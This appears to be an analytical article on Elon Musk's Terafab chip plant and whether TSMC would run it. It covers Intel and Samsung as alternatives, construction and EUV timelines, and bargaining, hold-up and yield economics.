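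Wei's remark in October that TSMC didn't want to leave business to others is only weak evidence that he wants this deal. He said much the same in April, when an analyst asked about competition in packaging. But in July he welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology, EMIB-T, because TSMC's own packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting its customers' growth. So TSMC will let a competitor take work when that helps it sell more wafers.

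TSMC has more reason to worry about Intel making the wafers. If the talks fail and Musk commits fully to Intel's 14A, Intel will gain a large customer for a process that competes directly with TSMC's. Other customers might then take Intel more seriously. TSMC might accept a less profitable deal at Terafab to prevent this, although Wei's condition suggests limits to what it would give up.

TSMC also has political and financial reasons to build more in the United States. Wei credited the federal, state and city governments and TSMC's American customers with supporting the extra Arizona investment. Under terms the US government announced in January 2026, Taiwanese chipmakers building American plants could import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying certain tariffs during construction.

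But TSMC can satisfy American officials by building in Arizona, or in Texas without Musk. The government's interest in Terafab is also mixed, because it agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel and would benefit if Musk chose Intel's process. Political pressure could push TSMC toward a deal, but it could also make TSMC wary of appearing to drive Intel out of one.

### The cost of another overseas fab

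Huang said in October that overseas fabs would lower TSMC's gross margin by almost two percentage points in 2026, and by three to four points in the next few years as more American fabs start up.

At the revenue TSMC expects for the fourth quarter, each point of gross margin is worth about $2.1 billion a year, so losing three to four points would cost between $6.4 billion and $8.5 billion a year. TSMC can afford that, since it still expects a fourth-quarter gross margin of 65 to 67 percent. But the cost gives it a reason to be selective about further sites, and to ask Musk's companies to pay for the building and tools or accept higher prices.

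The estimate covers TSMC's overseas fabs as a group, so it doesn't show what a plant in Grimes County would cost. A plant there would need new local staff and suppliers. In Arizona, TSMC can share both among several fabs, and Huang expects costs there to fall as operations grow. If TSMC only wanted more American capacity, another fab in Phoenix would probably be cheaper to run.

### Intel

Intel is Musk's most important alternative because it might let his companies run the plant. Intel said in April 2026 that it would join Terafab, but six months later the companies still hadn't revealed how they would work together (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*).

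Intel stayed in the project despite the rumors about TSMC. *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Intel reaffirmed the 14A deal in early October and that Tan said that month the cooperation would continue. Tan had an incentive to be reassuring. But Intel isn't obliged to stay, and the published terms don't establish who would run a 14A line in Texas. Intel normally runs the fabs that use its processes. For example, it kept operating control of two new Arizona fabs when it sold 49 percent of them to the investment firm Brookfield in 2022.

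Intel needs customers more than TSMC does. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might pause or abandon its 14A process if it couldn't find a major outside customer. That gives Intel good reason to offer Musk terms that TSMC would refuse, perhaps including the right to run the process with his own staff.

The weakness of this alternative is that 14A is new. Intel began mass production with the previous generation, 18A, only in 2025, and said that autumn that yields were high enough to supply customers but too low for normal profit margins. In 2025 it planned to start risk production (trial runs before full production) on 14A in 2027. If Terafab used 14A in late 2028, its staff would be learning to run a fab around the time Intel was learning to run the process.

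Intel could reduce the risk by making the first chips in its own fabs and sending engineers to Texas later. But then Musk would be buying chips from a foundry again, at least for the first few years.

### Samsung

In July 2025 Samsung disclosed a contract worth about $16.5 billion that runs until the end of 2033, and Musk confirmed that Tesla was the customer. Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, is to make Tesla's AI6 chip. The contract averages about $2 billion a year, or roughly 1 percent of TSMC's expected revenue for 2026, so TSMC could easily do without an order of that size. Musk wrote that the real output would probably be several times higher.

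Musk also said Samsung had agreed to let Tesla help make production at the plant more efficient, and that he would walk the production line himself. This may be the closest thing he has to a say in how a leading-edge fab works. But Samsung owns and runs the fab, so the deal doesn't give him what he said he wanted on October 7.

More orders from Samsung would still be a sensible fallback. The company has experience, an American plant and large profits from memory chips that it could invest in more capacity. But it has had trouble with yields on recent processes and, despite its experience, has been slow to open its plant in Taylor, in central Texas. Samsung announced the plant in November 2021 and planned to open it in the second half of 2024, but later moved the opening to 2026, partly because it lacked customers.

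### Existing orders at TSMC

Tesla is still a TSMC customer, and Musk can keep buying from TSMC even if he and the company can't agree about Terafab. In 2025 he said both TSMC and Samsung would make Tesla's AI5 chip.

TSMC would have little to gain from punishing Musk by cutting his orders. Wei said in April that TSMC doesn't "play favorites among our customers" when capacity is tight, and breaking that promise would worry customers far larger than Tesla. Musk's bigger problem is that he may get fewer chips than he wants in a shortage even if TSMC treats him like any other customer.

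Musk also depends on TSMC indirectly, because it makes Nvidia's leading AI processors. Tom's Hardware reports that his AI companies want 13 gigawatts of computing power by the end of 2027 and are planning a cluster with 440,000 Nvidia processors. Thirteen gigawatts would be enormous by present standards, but it is only 1.3 percent of the terawatt that Terafab is supposed to add each year. Buying from others can therefore keep Musk's companies supplied for now, but it can't come close to meeting the long-term plan.

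### Going alone

Building the plant without a chipmaker would be the slowest alternative, because Musk's companies would first have to develop a manufacturing process. If their engineers started in 2026 and took the five to seven years that Wei says TSMC needs, they would finish between 2031 and 2033. They would probably take longer, because they have no experience.

Even with IBM's help, Rapidus plans to take about five years to go from its founding in 2022 to volume production in 2027. Terafab's target is about two and a half years from Musk's announcement in March 2026. Musk might find a similar research partner, but his staff would still have to turn prototypes into a production process.

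The research fab near Austin could eventually make it more realistic for Musk to go alone. For the first phase in Grimes County, though, going alone can only sensibly mean that his employees run a manufacturing process from Intel or another chipmaker.

### Can Terafab make chips in volume by late 2028?

On SpaceX's October 20 investor call, Musk said the research fab should have its first working test chip in about May or June 2027. Volume production in Grimes County would follow in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He put "big error bars" on the schedule and said only that volume production by then was "in the set of possible outcomes."

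Construction time alone doesn't rule out Musk's date. Wei estimates two to three years to build a fab and another one to two to ramp up production. Counting from August 2026, when Texas announced the first phase, the fab would be finished between August 2028 and August 2029 and reach full output between August 2029 and August 2031. Chipmakers usually announce the start of volume production near the beginning of the ramp, so Musk's date would be just possible if everything went as fast as Wei thinks it can.

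Recent fabs have taken longer.

| Fab | Construction started | Volume production | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC's first Kumamoto fab | April 2022 | December 2024 | About 2 years 8 months |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | Spring 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3 years 6 months |
| Samsung's Taylor fab | 2022 | Planned for 2026 after delays | About 4 years |
| Terafab's first phase | Second half of 2026, if on schedule | Target of late 2028 | About 2 years |

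Kumamoto is the most encouraging case for Musk, since crews there worked day and night, but TSMC was installing processes it had run for years. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory and began making cars there within about a year, but Cherney notes that Musk's companies have missed many of his deadlines.

The time allowed for the process is harder to believe than the time allowed for the building. The first test chip will be SRAM, a simple memory used to find problems in a new process. TSMC's A14 test memories already had good yields in July 2026, but TSMC still planned only risk production for 2027 and volume production for 2028. Musk has allowed 13 to 19 months to go from a first working SRAM chip to volume production in a different fab with a new workforce. A working test chip could be stronger evidence of progress if it uses a process Intel has already debugged than if the process is built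 from scratch. Even then, a single working chip in mid-2027 would be little evidence of the yield of large processors.

Outside forecasts are much slower than Musk's schedule. Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) reports that a veteran semiconductor analyst expected the project to take five to ten years, which would mean 2031 to 2036, and to have no short- or medium-term effect on TSMC. But the analyst was talking about a massive complex, and SpaceX's own applications put the last phase of construction in 2035 and 2036. A small first fab could open years before the rest, so the forecast conflicts less with Musk's schedule than it first appears to.

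Terafab might produce the first wafers that Musk could call production in late 2028, but probably not large numbers of good processors. Those are more plausible between 2029 and 2031, if an experienced chipmaker provides the process and stays closely involved. TSMC could speed up the production ramp by operating the plant, but it couldn't do much about delays in construction, power connections or equipment deliveries. It would also need time to agree on a contract and move staff to Texas.

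### Getting the machines

The hardest machines to get are those that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Every leading-edge chipmaker needs them, and only ASML makes them. When an analyst asked on the October call whether SpaceX had ordered any, Musk didn't answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries. This suggests that orders exist, but he didn't say how many or for which kind of machine.

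The larger the plant, the harder it would be to get enough EUV machines. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each wafer needs 20 EUV printing steps and each machine can do 2,000 a day, or 60,000 a month. A fab making 20,000 wafers a month would need about seven machines. Making 300,000 logic wafers a month would take 100, more than twice the 44 EUV machines that ASML sold in 2024. The first phase could get its machines if ASML gave it some priority, but the full plan would need years of deliveries or a large increase in ASML's output.

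An analyst said on TSMC's July call that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028, and asked whether rivals might take the extra slots. New capacity that year would help Terafab's later phases more than its first, because a fab has to install and adjust its machines months before production begins. The machines for a 2028 start should arrive in 2027 or early 2028.

The equipment order also depends on whose process the fab will use. Intel designed 14A around High-NA EUV machines, ASML's newest and most expensive, though it has also prepared a version that doesn't need them. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt High-NA until 2030, according to 张. If Musk bought High-NA machines for Intel's process and then let TSMC take over, TSMC might have little use for them at first. Other tools differ less between companies, but changing the process after ordering would still waste time and money. Musk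 therefore needs to settle TSMC's role well before the fab is ready.

### Who is under more time pressure?

Musk is under more time pressure than TSMC. His target is only two years away, and he has to choose a process before he can order some of the machines. Spending on the first phase is also due to rise sharply in 2027. There is no time in the schedule for months of negotiation. TSMC can keep building elsewhere while it waits, and it hasn't promised anyone a Texas fab.

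The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 why this matters. In his model, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a gain, and delay makes the gain worth less to both. If they can reply to each other quickly, the first side's share is close to

r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which the first and second side lose value through delay. If waiting a year cost TSMC 5 percent of the value of a deal and Musk 15 percent, TSMC would get about three-quarters of the gain. These rates are invented, and the model assumes that both sides know them. It also deals with something easy to divide, like money, whereas only one company can run a production line. But a patient TSMC could hold out on who runs the plant and still ask for a good price.

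The pressure on Musk is largely self-imposed, which limits how much TSMC can exploit it. He set the 2028 date and could move it. Tesla could keep making cars with chips from Samsung and TSMC, and his AI companies could keep buying from Nvidia. A delay would mainly hurt the plans that depend on far more chips, such as the orbital data centers, and those face many other obstacles. It might also disappoint SpaceX's investors, though Musk's projects have often run late before.

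The early November report that Musk was softening, which 凤凰网 also covered, is consistent with this. If it is right, he may have decided that a fab run by TSMC in 2029 or 2030 was better than one run by his own staff several years later. But the report does not name its sources, and TSMC also gains if its suppliers believe that Musk is giving way.

### What could change the balance

Progress at Intel would help Musk most. If 14A reached good yields in Intel's own fabs in 2027, he could offer TSMC a choice between accepting his terms and losing his orders to a stronger competitor. If 14A were delayed or had poor yields, TSMC could wait for him to come back. A working test chip at the research fab in mid-2027 would help him a little, mainly by making his threat to run the plant himself more believable.

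If demand for AI chips fell, TSMC would have idle machines and would want Musk's orders more, but it would have less reason to open another fab. Musk could probably get good prices and a generous capacity reservation from TSMC, which would weaken his case for building Terafab, since the reason he gave for the project in April was the chip shortage.

Machine deliveries could shift the balance sooner. If Musk had firm orders for EUV machines to be delivered in 2027 and 2028, and they suited TSMC's processes, TSMC might gain capacity faster by working with him than by waiting for its own machines. Firm orders for Intel's version of the machines would make a deal with TSMC harder, but would also show that Musk was serious about doing without TSMC. Musk has not said what he has ordered, and he may be withholding this deliberately because TSMC would also like to know.

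## Would a TSMC-run Terafab still give Musk his own chip supply?

A TSMC-run plant could give Musk's companies most of the chips they wanted from Terafab, but much less say in how TSMC made them. With a good contract, they could claim a fixed number of wafers every month, even in a shortage. They probably couldn't rebuild the machines as they liked, and they would save money only if TSMC gave up part of its usual profit.

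### What Musk wanted from his own plant

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended S-1 filing, gives the fullest list of aims. SpaceX wrote that it wanted Terafab to relieve future chip shortages, improve the performance of its computers and "potentially" reduce their cost. It also wanted faster development cycles and chips designed for use in space. TeraFab AI told Texas that it wanted every stage of production on one campus, and in October Musk added his plan to redesign standard machines.

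SpaceX has little protection against a chip shortage. It said in an April draft that it had no long-term contracts with "many" of its direct chip suppliers, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs* (2026). In the amended version, it said it had none with any of them and bought all its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, through individual purchase orders. It warned that suppliers could serve its competitors first, raise prices at short notice or demand large prepayments. Musk said on SpaceX's second-quarter call that he expected to get only "a very small percentage" of Nvidia's GPUs the next year, Duprey reports.

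Nvidia protects its supply much better than SpaceX does. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet* puts Nvidia's inventory, purchase commitments and prepayments at $145 billion, more than eight times the budget for Terafab's first phase. So even an ordinary capacity reservation at TSMC would improve SpaceX's position.

But reserved wafers wouldn't get SpaceX more Nvidia GPUs unless Nvidia agreed to have them made on those wafers, so Musk's companies would need good processors of their own. Even with Terafab, SpaceX expects to keep buying "a significant portion" of its computing hardware from other companies.

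### What a contract could secure

| Aim | What TSMC could promise | What TSMC would still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enough volume | A fixed number of wafers a month | How to staff and ramp up the plant |
| Priority in a shortage | First claim on the plant's output | Which problems to fix first |
| Lower cost | A price formula or a limit on its fee | How efficiently to run the plant |
| Faster design changes | A quota of urgent batches | Whether to change the process |
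| Freedom to redesign tools | Trials on a few machines | Which machines to use in production |
| All stages on one site | Delivery to packaging and test plants next door | How to schedule its own line |

Volume is the easiest aim to put in a contract, at least for the first phase. Musk's companies would probably have to sign a take-or-pay contract, which requires the buyer to pay for the agreed volume even if it doesn't take it all. SpaceX already accepts such terms in multi-year commitments to cloud providers for some of the computing it rents.

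Later phases would be harder to agree on. Miley (2026), in *5 Questions About SpaceX’s Computer Chip Ambitions*, traces the size of the project to Musk's forecast of how many chips he will need, but TSMC makes its own estimates of what customers will buy. A contract could let Musk's companies demand another phase if they paid for it in advance. But TSMC would need thousands of trained people to run that phase, so the company might refuse to promise a date.

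How easily Musk's engineers could change a chip at a TSMC-run plant would depend on the change. Foundries already offer to move urgent batches ahead of others for a higher price, and a contract could guarantee a number of these each month so that engineers could test new versions sooner. Engineers could also protect a chip against radiation in space by adding spare circuits and error checks, which TSMC could make with its normal process. If they wanted different materials or transistors, TSMC would have to change that process, and it might not consider this worthwhile for one customer.

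Developing new chipmaking tools is the aim that fits worst with Wei's condition. Musk's engineers could develop machines at the research fab near Austin and offer TSMC the ones that worked. TSMC might accept a machine that was clearly better, but only after seeing a lot of evidence. Musk could not try something on the main line just because he thought it would work.

All the stages could still share a campus if TSMC ran only the logic fab. Being next door would save little time, since a wafer spends months in the fab and a flight to another plant takes a day or two. The greater benefit would be that engineers from each stage could work on problems together, which they could still do to the extent that TSMC let them see its data.

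Terafab might also have to make more chip designs than Musk planned. At the launch in March, he described two facilities that would each make one design, one for Tesla and one for SpaceX, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin*. A plant that also served TSMC's other customers would have to switch between many designs.

Some of Musk's supply might not need TSMC. In May, The Next Web (2026) wrote that Terafab would most likely start with packaging and with older processes for Starlink's radio and custom chips. Musk's companies could perhaps learn to do this work themselves, which would give them a small supply of their own simpler chips while TSMC made the AI processors.

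### The risk of hold-up

Companies usually buy from a specialist when the specialist can make something more cheaply. The economist Oliver Williamson, and later Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian in a 1978 paper, explained why a company might make it itself. Once one side has spent money on something that is worth much less outside the deal, the other side can demand better terms, which economists call hold-up.

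Suppose Musk's companies spent $12 billion on a plant for TSMC's process, and the plant would be worth only $5 billion under a different operator, after subtracting the cost of new tools and lost time. TSMC could demand up to $7 billion in extra fees before Musk's companies would be better off replacing it. Klein, Crawford and Alchian called this $7 billion difference an appropriable quasi-rent. If Musk's companies expected such a demand, they might not build the plant.

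Their best-known example was Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. In 1919 GM agreed to buy almost all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 percent. Klein and his co-authors argued that Fisher exploited the contract when demand rose by using too much labor and refusing to build plants near GM's. GM bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Other economists, including Ronald Coase, later disputed this account and found that Fisher had built plants near GM's.

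The case is relevant to Terafab even if Coase was right. GM had owned 60 percent of Fisher since 1919, but the Fisher brothers still managed it, so majority ownership didn't by itself give GM daily control. The price formula also shows the danger of paying an operator its costs plus a percentage, because the operator earns more when its costs rise. Musk's companies could avoid this by paying a fixed fee for each working chip, but TSMC would then want more control over the tools and the building, because it would lose money if either was bad.

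TSMC has good reasons not to exploit Musk, since it would want his later orders and its other customers' trust. But exploitation can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary price rise, especially when TSMC's costs have gone up. If TSMC installed its own tools on SpaceX's land, SpaceX could also exploit TSMC by demanding better terms.

### Decisions that no contract lists

If a machine fails while a Tesla batch and another customer's batch are waiting for it, the shift manager has to decide which goes first on the next free machine. If the Arizona fab has the same fault and TSMC has only one spare part, someone also has to decide which fab gets it.

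Grossman and Hart argued that the right to make decisions a contract doesn't cover should go to the side whose effort matters most to the result and is hardest to specify in the contract. At Terafab this would probably be TSMC at first, since its engineers would have to find the flaws that lower the yield. It might be Musk's companies if most of the gain came from new machines or from changing the process to suit their chips. Musk and Wei seem to disagree about which work matters more, and TSMC's record gives Wei the better case for the first few years.

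In Grossman and Hart's model, control comes from owning the physical assets, but that control is less useful to an owner who doesn't know how to use them. In 1997 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which often belongs to whoever has the information. If TSMC told SpaceX that a machine needed two weeks of maintenance, SpaceX could legally object as the owner, but it would have little basis for saying that one week was enough.

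Musk's companies could reduce this problem by hiring independent experts to inspect the plant and paying TSMC a bonus for high output. They could also ask for step-in rights, which would let them take over if TSMC performed badly. But the threat would be weak unless TSMC agreed to hand over its process in that event, which would amount to a technology licence.

Tesla and SpaceX could still have disputes if they ran the plant themselves. They have different shareholders, and in May Electrek found no disclosed financial terms for Terafab and no arrangement for sharing its revenue or intellectual property. In a shortage, Tesla would want chips for cars and robots, while SpaceX would want them for data centers. If SpaceX owned and ran the plant, Tesla could face the same kind of hold-up that SpaceX fears from TSMC. Williamson also warned that a company's own plant may become less efficient when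 its internal customers can't buy elsewhere.

### A shortage at a plant making 50,000 wafers a month

Suppose the plant normally makes 50,000 wafers a month, 30,000 for Musk's companies and 20,000 for TSMC's other customers. If output falls by a third, to about 33,300, the number Musk's companies get depends on the rule for sharing the remaining wafers.

| Position of Musk's companies | Sharing rule | Wafers a month |
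| --- | --- | --- |
| Full control | They take what they need first | 30,000, or up to 33,300 |
| Firm reservation of 30,000 wafers | TSMC fills the reservation first | 30,000 |
| Reservation of 60 percent of output | They get 60 percent of whatever the plant makes | 20,000 |
| Ordinary customer, equal treatment | TSMC cuts every order by a third | 20,000 |
| Ordinary customer, others have firm reservations | TSMC fills the others' 20,000 first | 13,300 |

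A firm reservation of the plant's output could protect Musk's companies almost as well as running the plant. The wording would matter a lot, since "30,000 wafers" and "60 percent of output" mean the same thing only when the plant runs normally. TSMC would also want an exception for events it couldn't prevent, such as a storm or a power failure. If SpaceX supplied the power, the two sides might disagree about who caused the failure.

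Ordinary customers also have a reason to exaggerate their orders. If TSMC shared wafers in proportion to orders and its other customers doubled theirs to 40,000, Musk's companies would get only about 14,300 wafers for an honest order of 30,000. Musk's companies could exaggerate too, but they'd risk having to pay for chips they didn't need.

Full control would help more when the plant worked normally but the whole world was short of chips. Musk's companies could then take all 50,000 wafers, provided they hadn't promised any to others. A reservation would still get them only 30,000. Even with full control, the US government could require them to fill certain defense orders first under the Defense Production Act.

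The comparison changes if yield differs. At the defect densities in the earlier example, an experienced operator might get 49 working large chips from each wafer and a beginner 27. If Musk's companies ran the plant themselves, they would get about 810,000 chips from 30,000 wafers. As an ordinary TSMC customer with 20,000 wafers, they'd get about 980,000. In a shortage, they could have more chips under TSMC's control than under their own, at least while their staff were learning. Because yield matters this much, they'd want TSMC to promise working chips rather than wafers.

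### How bad could Musk's yield be before buying was cheaper?

At TSMC's operating margin of 58.7 percent, customers pay about 2.4 times its cost. This leaves a lot of room for a less efficient plant that doesn't have to earn a profit. The yield it needs is

captive plant's yield ÷ TSMC's yield = k × (1 − m)

where k is the captive plant's cost per wafer divided by TSMC's, and m is TSMC's operating margin. If both plants had the same cost per wafer, k would be 1 and the captive plant would break even at about 41 percent of TSMC's yield.

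Musk's plant could break even with a much higher defect density than TSMC's. If TSMC had 0.1 defects per cm², Musk's plant could have almost 0.25 on the 6 cm² chip and almost 1.0 on a 1 cm² chip.

But the costs wouldn't be equal. The next table assumes a TSMC price of $20,000 a wafer and a captive plant designed for 50,000 wafers a month. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The last column shows what happens if TSMC has the same costs but lowers its price until its margin on these wafers is only 50 percent.

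| Assumption about the captive plant | Cost per wafer | Yield needed, compared with TSMC's | Yield needed if TSMC's margin is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same costs as TSMC | $8,260 | 41% | 50% |
| Manufacturing costs 50% more | $11,620 | 58% | 70% |
| Process development and administration cost $3 billion a year | $15,080 | 75% | 91% |
| The plant runs at three-quarters of capacity | about $19,270 | 96% | 117% |

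These costs are invented, except those taken from TSMC's margins, but they show how quickly the advantage could disappear. The last row assumes that three-quarters of the manufacturing cost stays the same when the plant makes fewer wafers, which is plausible because expensive machines lose value even when idle. At 117 percent, Musk's plant would need a better yield than TSMC's to break even.

TSMC probably earns a lower margin on its newest wafers than its company average, which includes older fabs whose machines it has already written off. Its managers said in October 2025 that N2 would lower the company's margin at first but should eventually be more profitable than N3, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Musk would want one of these new processes. But TSMC could raise its prices while chips were scarce, which would make a captive plant look better.

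If Terafab reached its full scale of 300,000 logic wafers a month, spending $3 billion a year on process development would come to about $830 a wafer instead of $5,000. Costs per wafer would therefore be highest in the first phase, and Musk would have to accept them for several years in the hope of reaching the larger scale. His companies could also license Intel's process and pay a royalty, which might be cheaper than developing their own.

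The table leaves out the return investors expect on their money. At 10 percent a year, each $10 billion invested in the plant would add almost $1,700 to the cost of a wafer if the plant made 50,000 wafers a month. Part of TSMC's profit covers the same kind of return, so Musk couldn't treat all of that profit as a saving.

### Would a TSMC-run plant be cheaper?

If TSMC owned the plant, Musk's companies would pay roughly TSMC's normal price for wafers. If Musk's companies owned it and paid TSMC to run it, their cost would depend on the fee. TSMC normally makes a profit of about $11,700 on a $20,000 wafer. If the Texas plant's manufacturing costs were 50 percent above TSMC's average and TSMC accepted half its normal profit as a fee, a wafer would cost Musk's companies about $17,500, or 13 percent less than the normal price.

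If TSMC insisted on its full normal profit, the wafer would cost about $23,400, more than the normal price. TSMC might accept less because Musk's companies would be paying for the building and tools. But it would want compensation for having its best engineers run his plant instead of one that served other customers. A TSMC-run plant therefore probably wouldn't be much cheaper for Musk than ordinary orders from TSMC.

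The higher price could still be worthwhile. SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Duprey. If a chip shortage left part of that equipment waiting for processors, the delay could easily cost more than a few thousand dollars a wafer. The main reason for a TSMC-run Terafab is insurance against such a shortage, and Musk could get much of that protection by reserving capacity long-term at one of TSMC's existing sites.

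### What the condition means for other buyers of AI chips

Terafab could have made advanced chipmaking less concentrated. In a report on the tax filing, the radio station WDEZ said the plant could make Musk's companies less dependent on suppliers such as Samsung and TSMC. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) said the project's main aim was to reduce dependence on outside capacity. If TSMC ran the plant, Musk's companies would depend more on TSMC as a company, though less on its factories in Taiwan.

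A Texas plant would still make the supply of AI chips safer in some ways. It could keep running after an earthquake in Taiwan, and perhaps for a while during a blockade. It would help less if a process used in all of TSMC's fabs had a flaw, or if TSMC stopped developing new processes. TSMC would still decide how to divide most of its capacity among competing AI companies, and a contract with Musk's companies could leave less for the others.

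Other companies also want alternatives to TSMC. In May The Next Web reported that Apple had been talking to Intel and Samsung about spreading its orders among more foundries. If Musk chose TSMC over Intel for the first phase, Intel could lose one of the large customers it needs for 14A. Apple and others might then find it harder to get good terms from TSMC, because they'd have one fewer credible alternative.

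The effect would be small at first, because one new fab wouldn't change TSMC's market share much. The later phases could matter far more, since 300,000 logic wafers a month would be a large part of the world's advanced capacity. Musk's companies could preserve some competition by letting TSMC run only one phase and keeping the right to choose Intel, Samsung or their own staff to run the next.

Wei's condition would make chipmaking more concentrated only if Musk had a workable alternative. If his staff could run Intel's process well, a TSMC-run plant would keep a new producer out of the market and take business from Intel. If they couldn't, his companies would buy their chips from TSMC or Samsung anyway.
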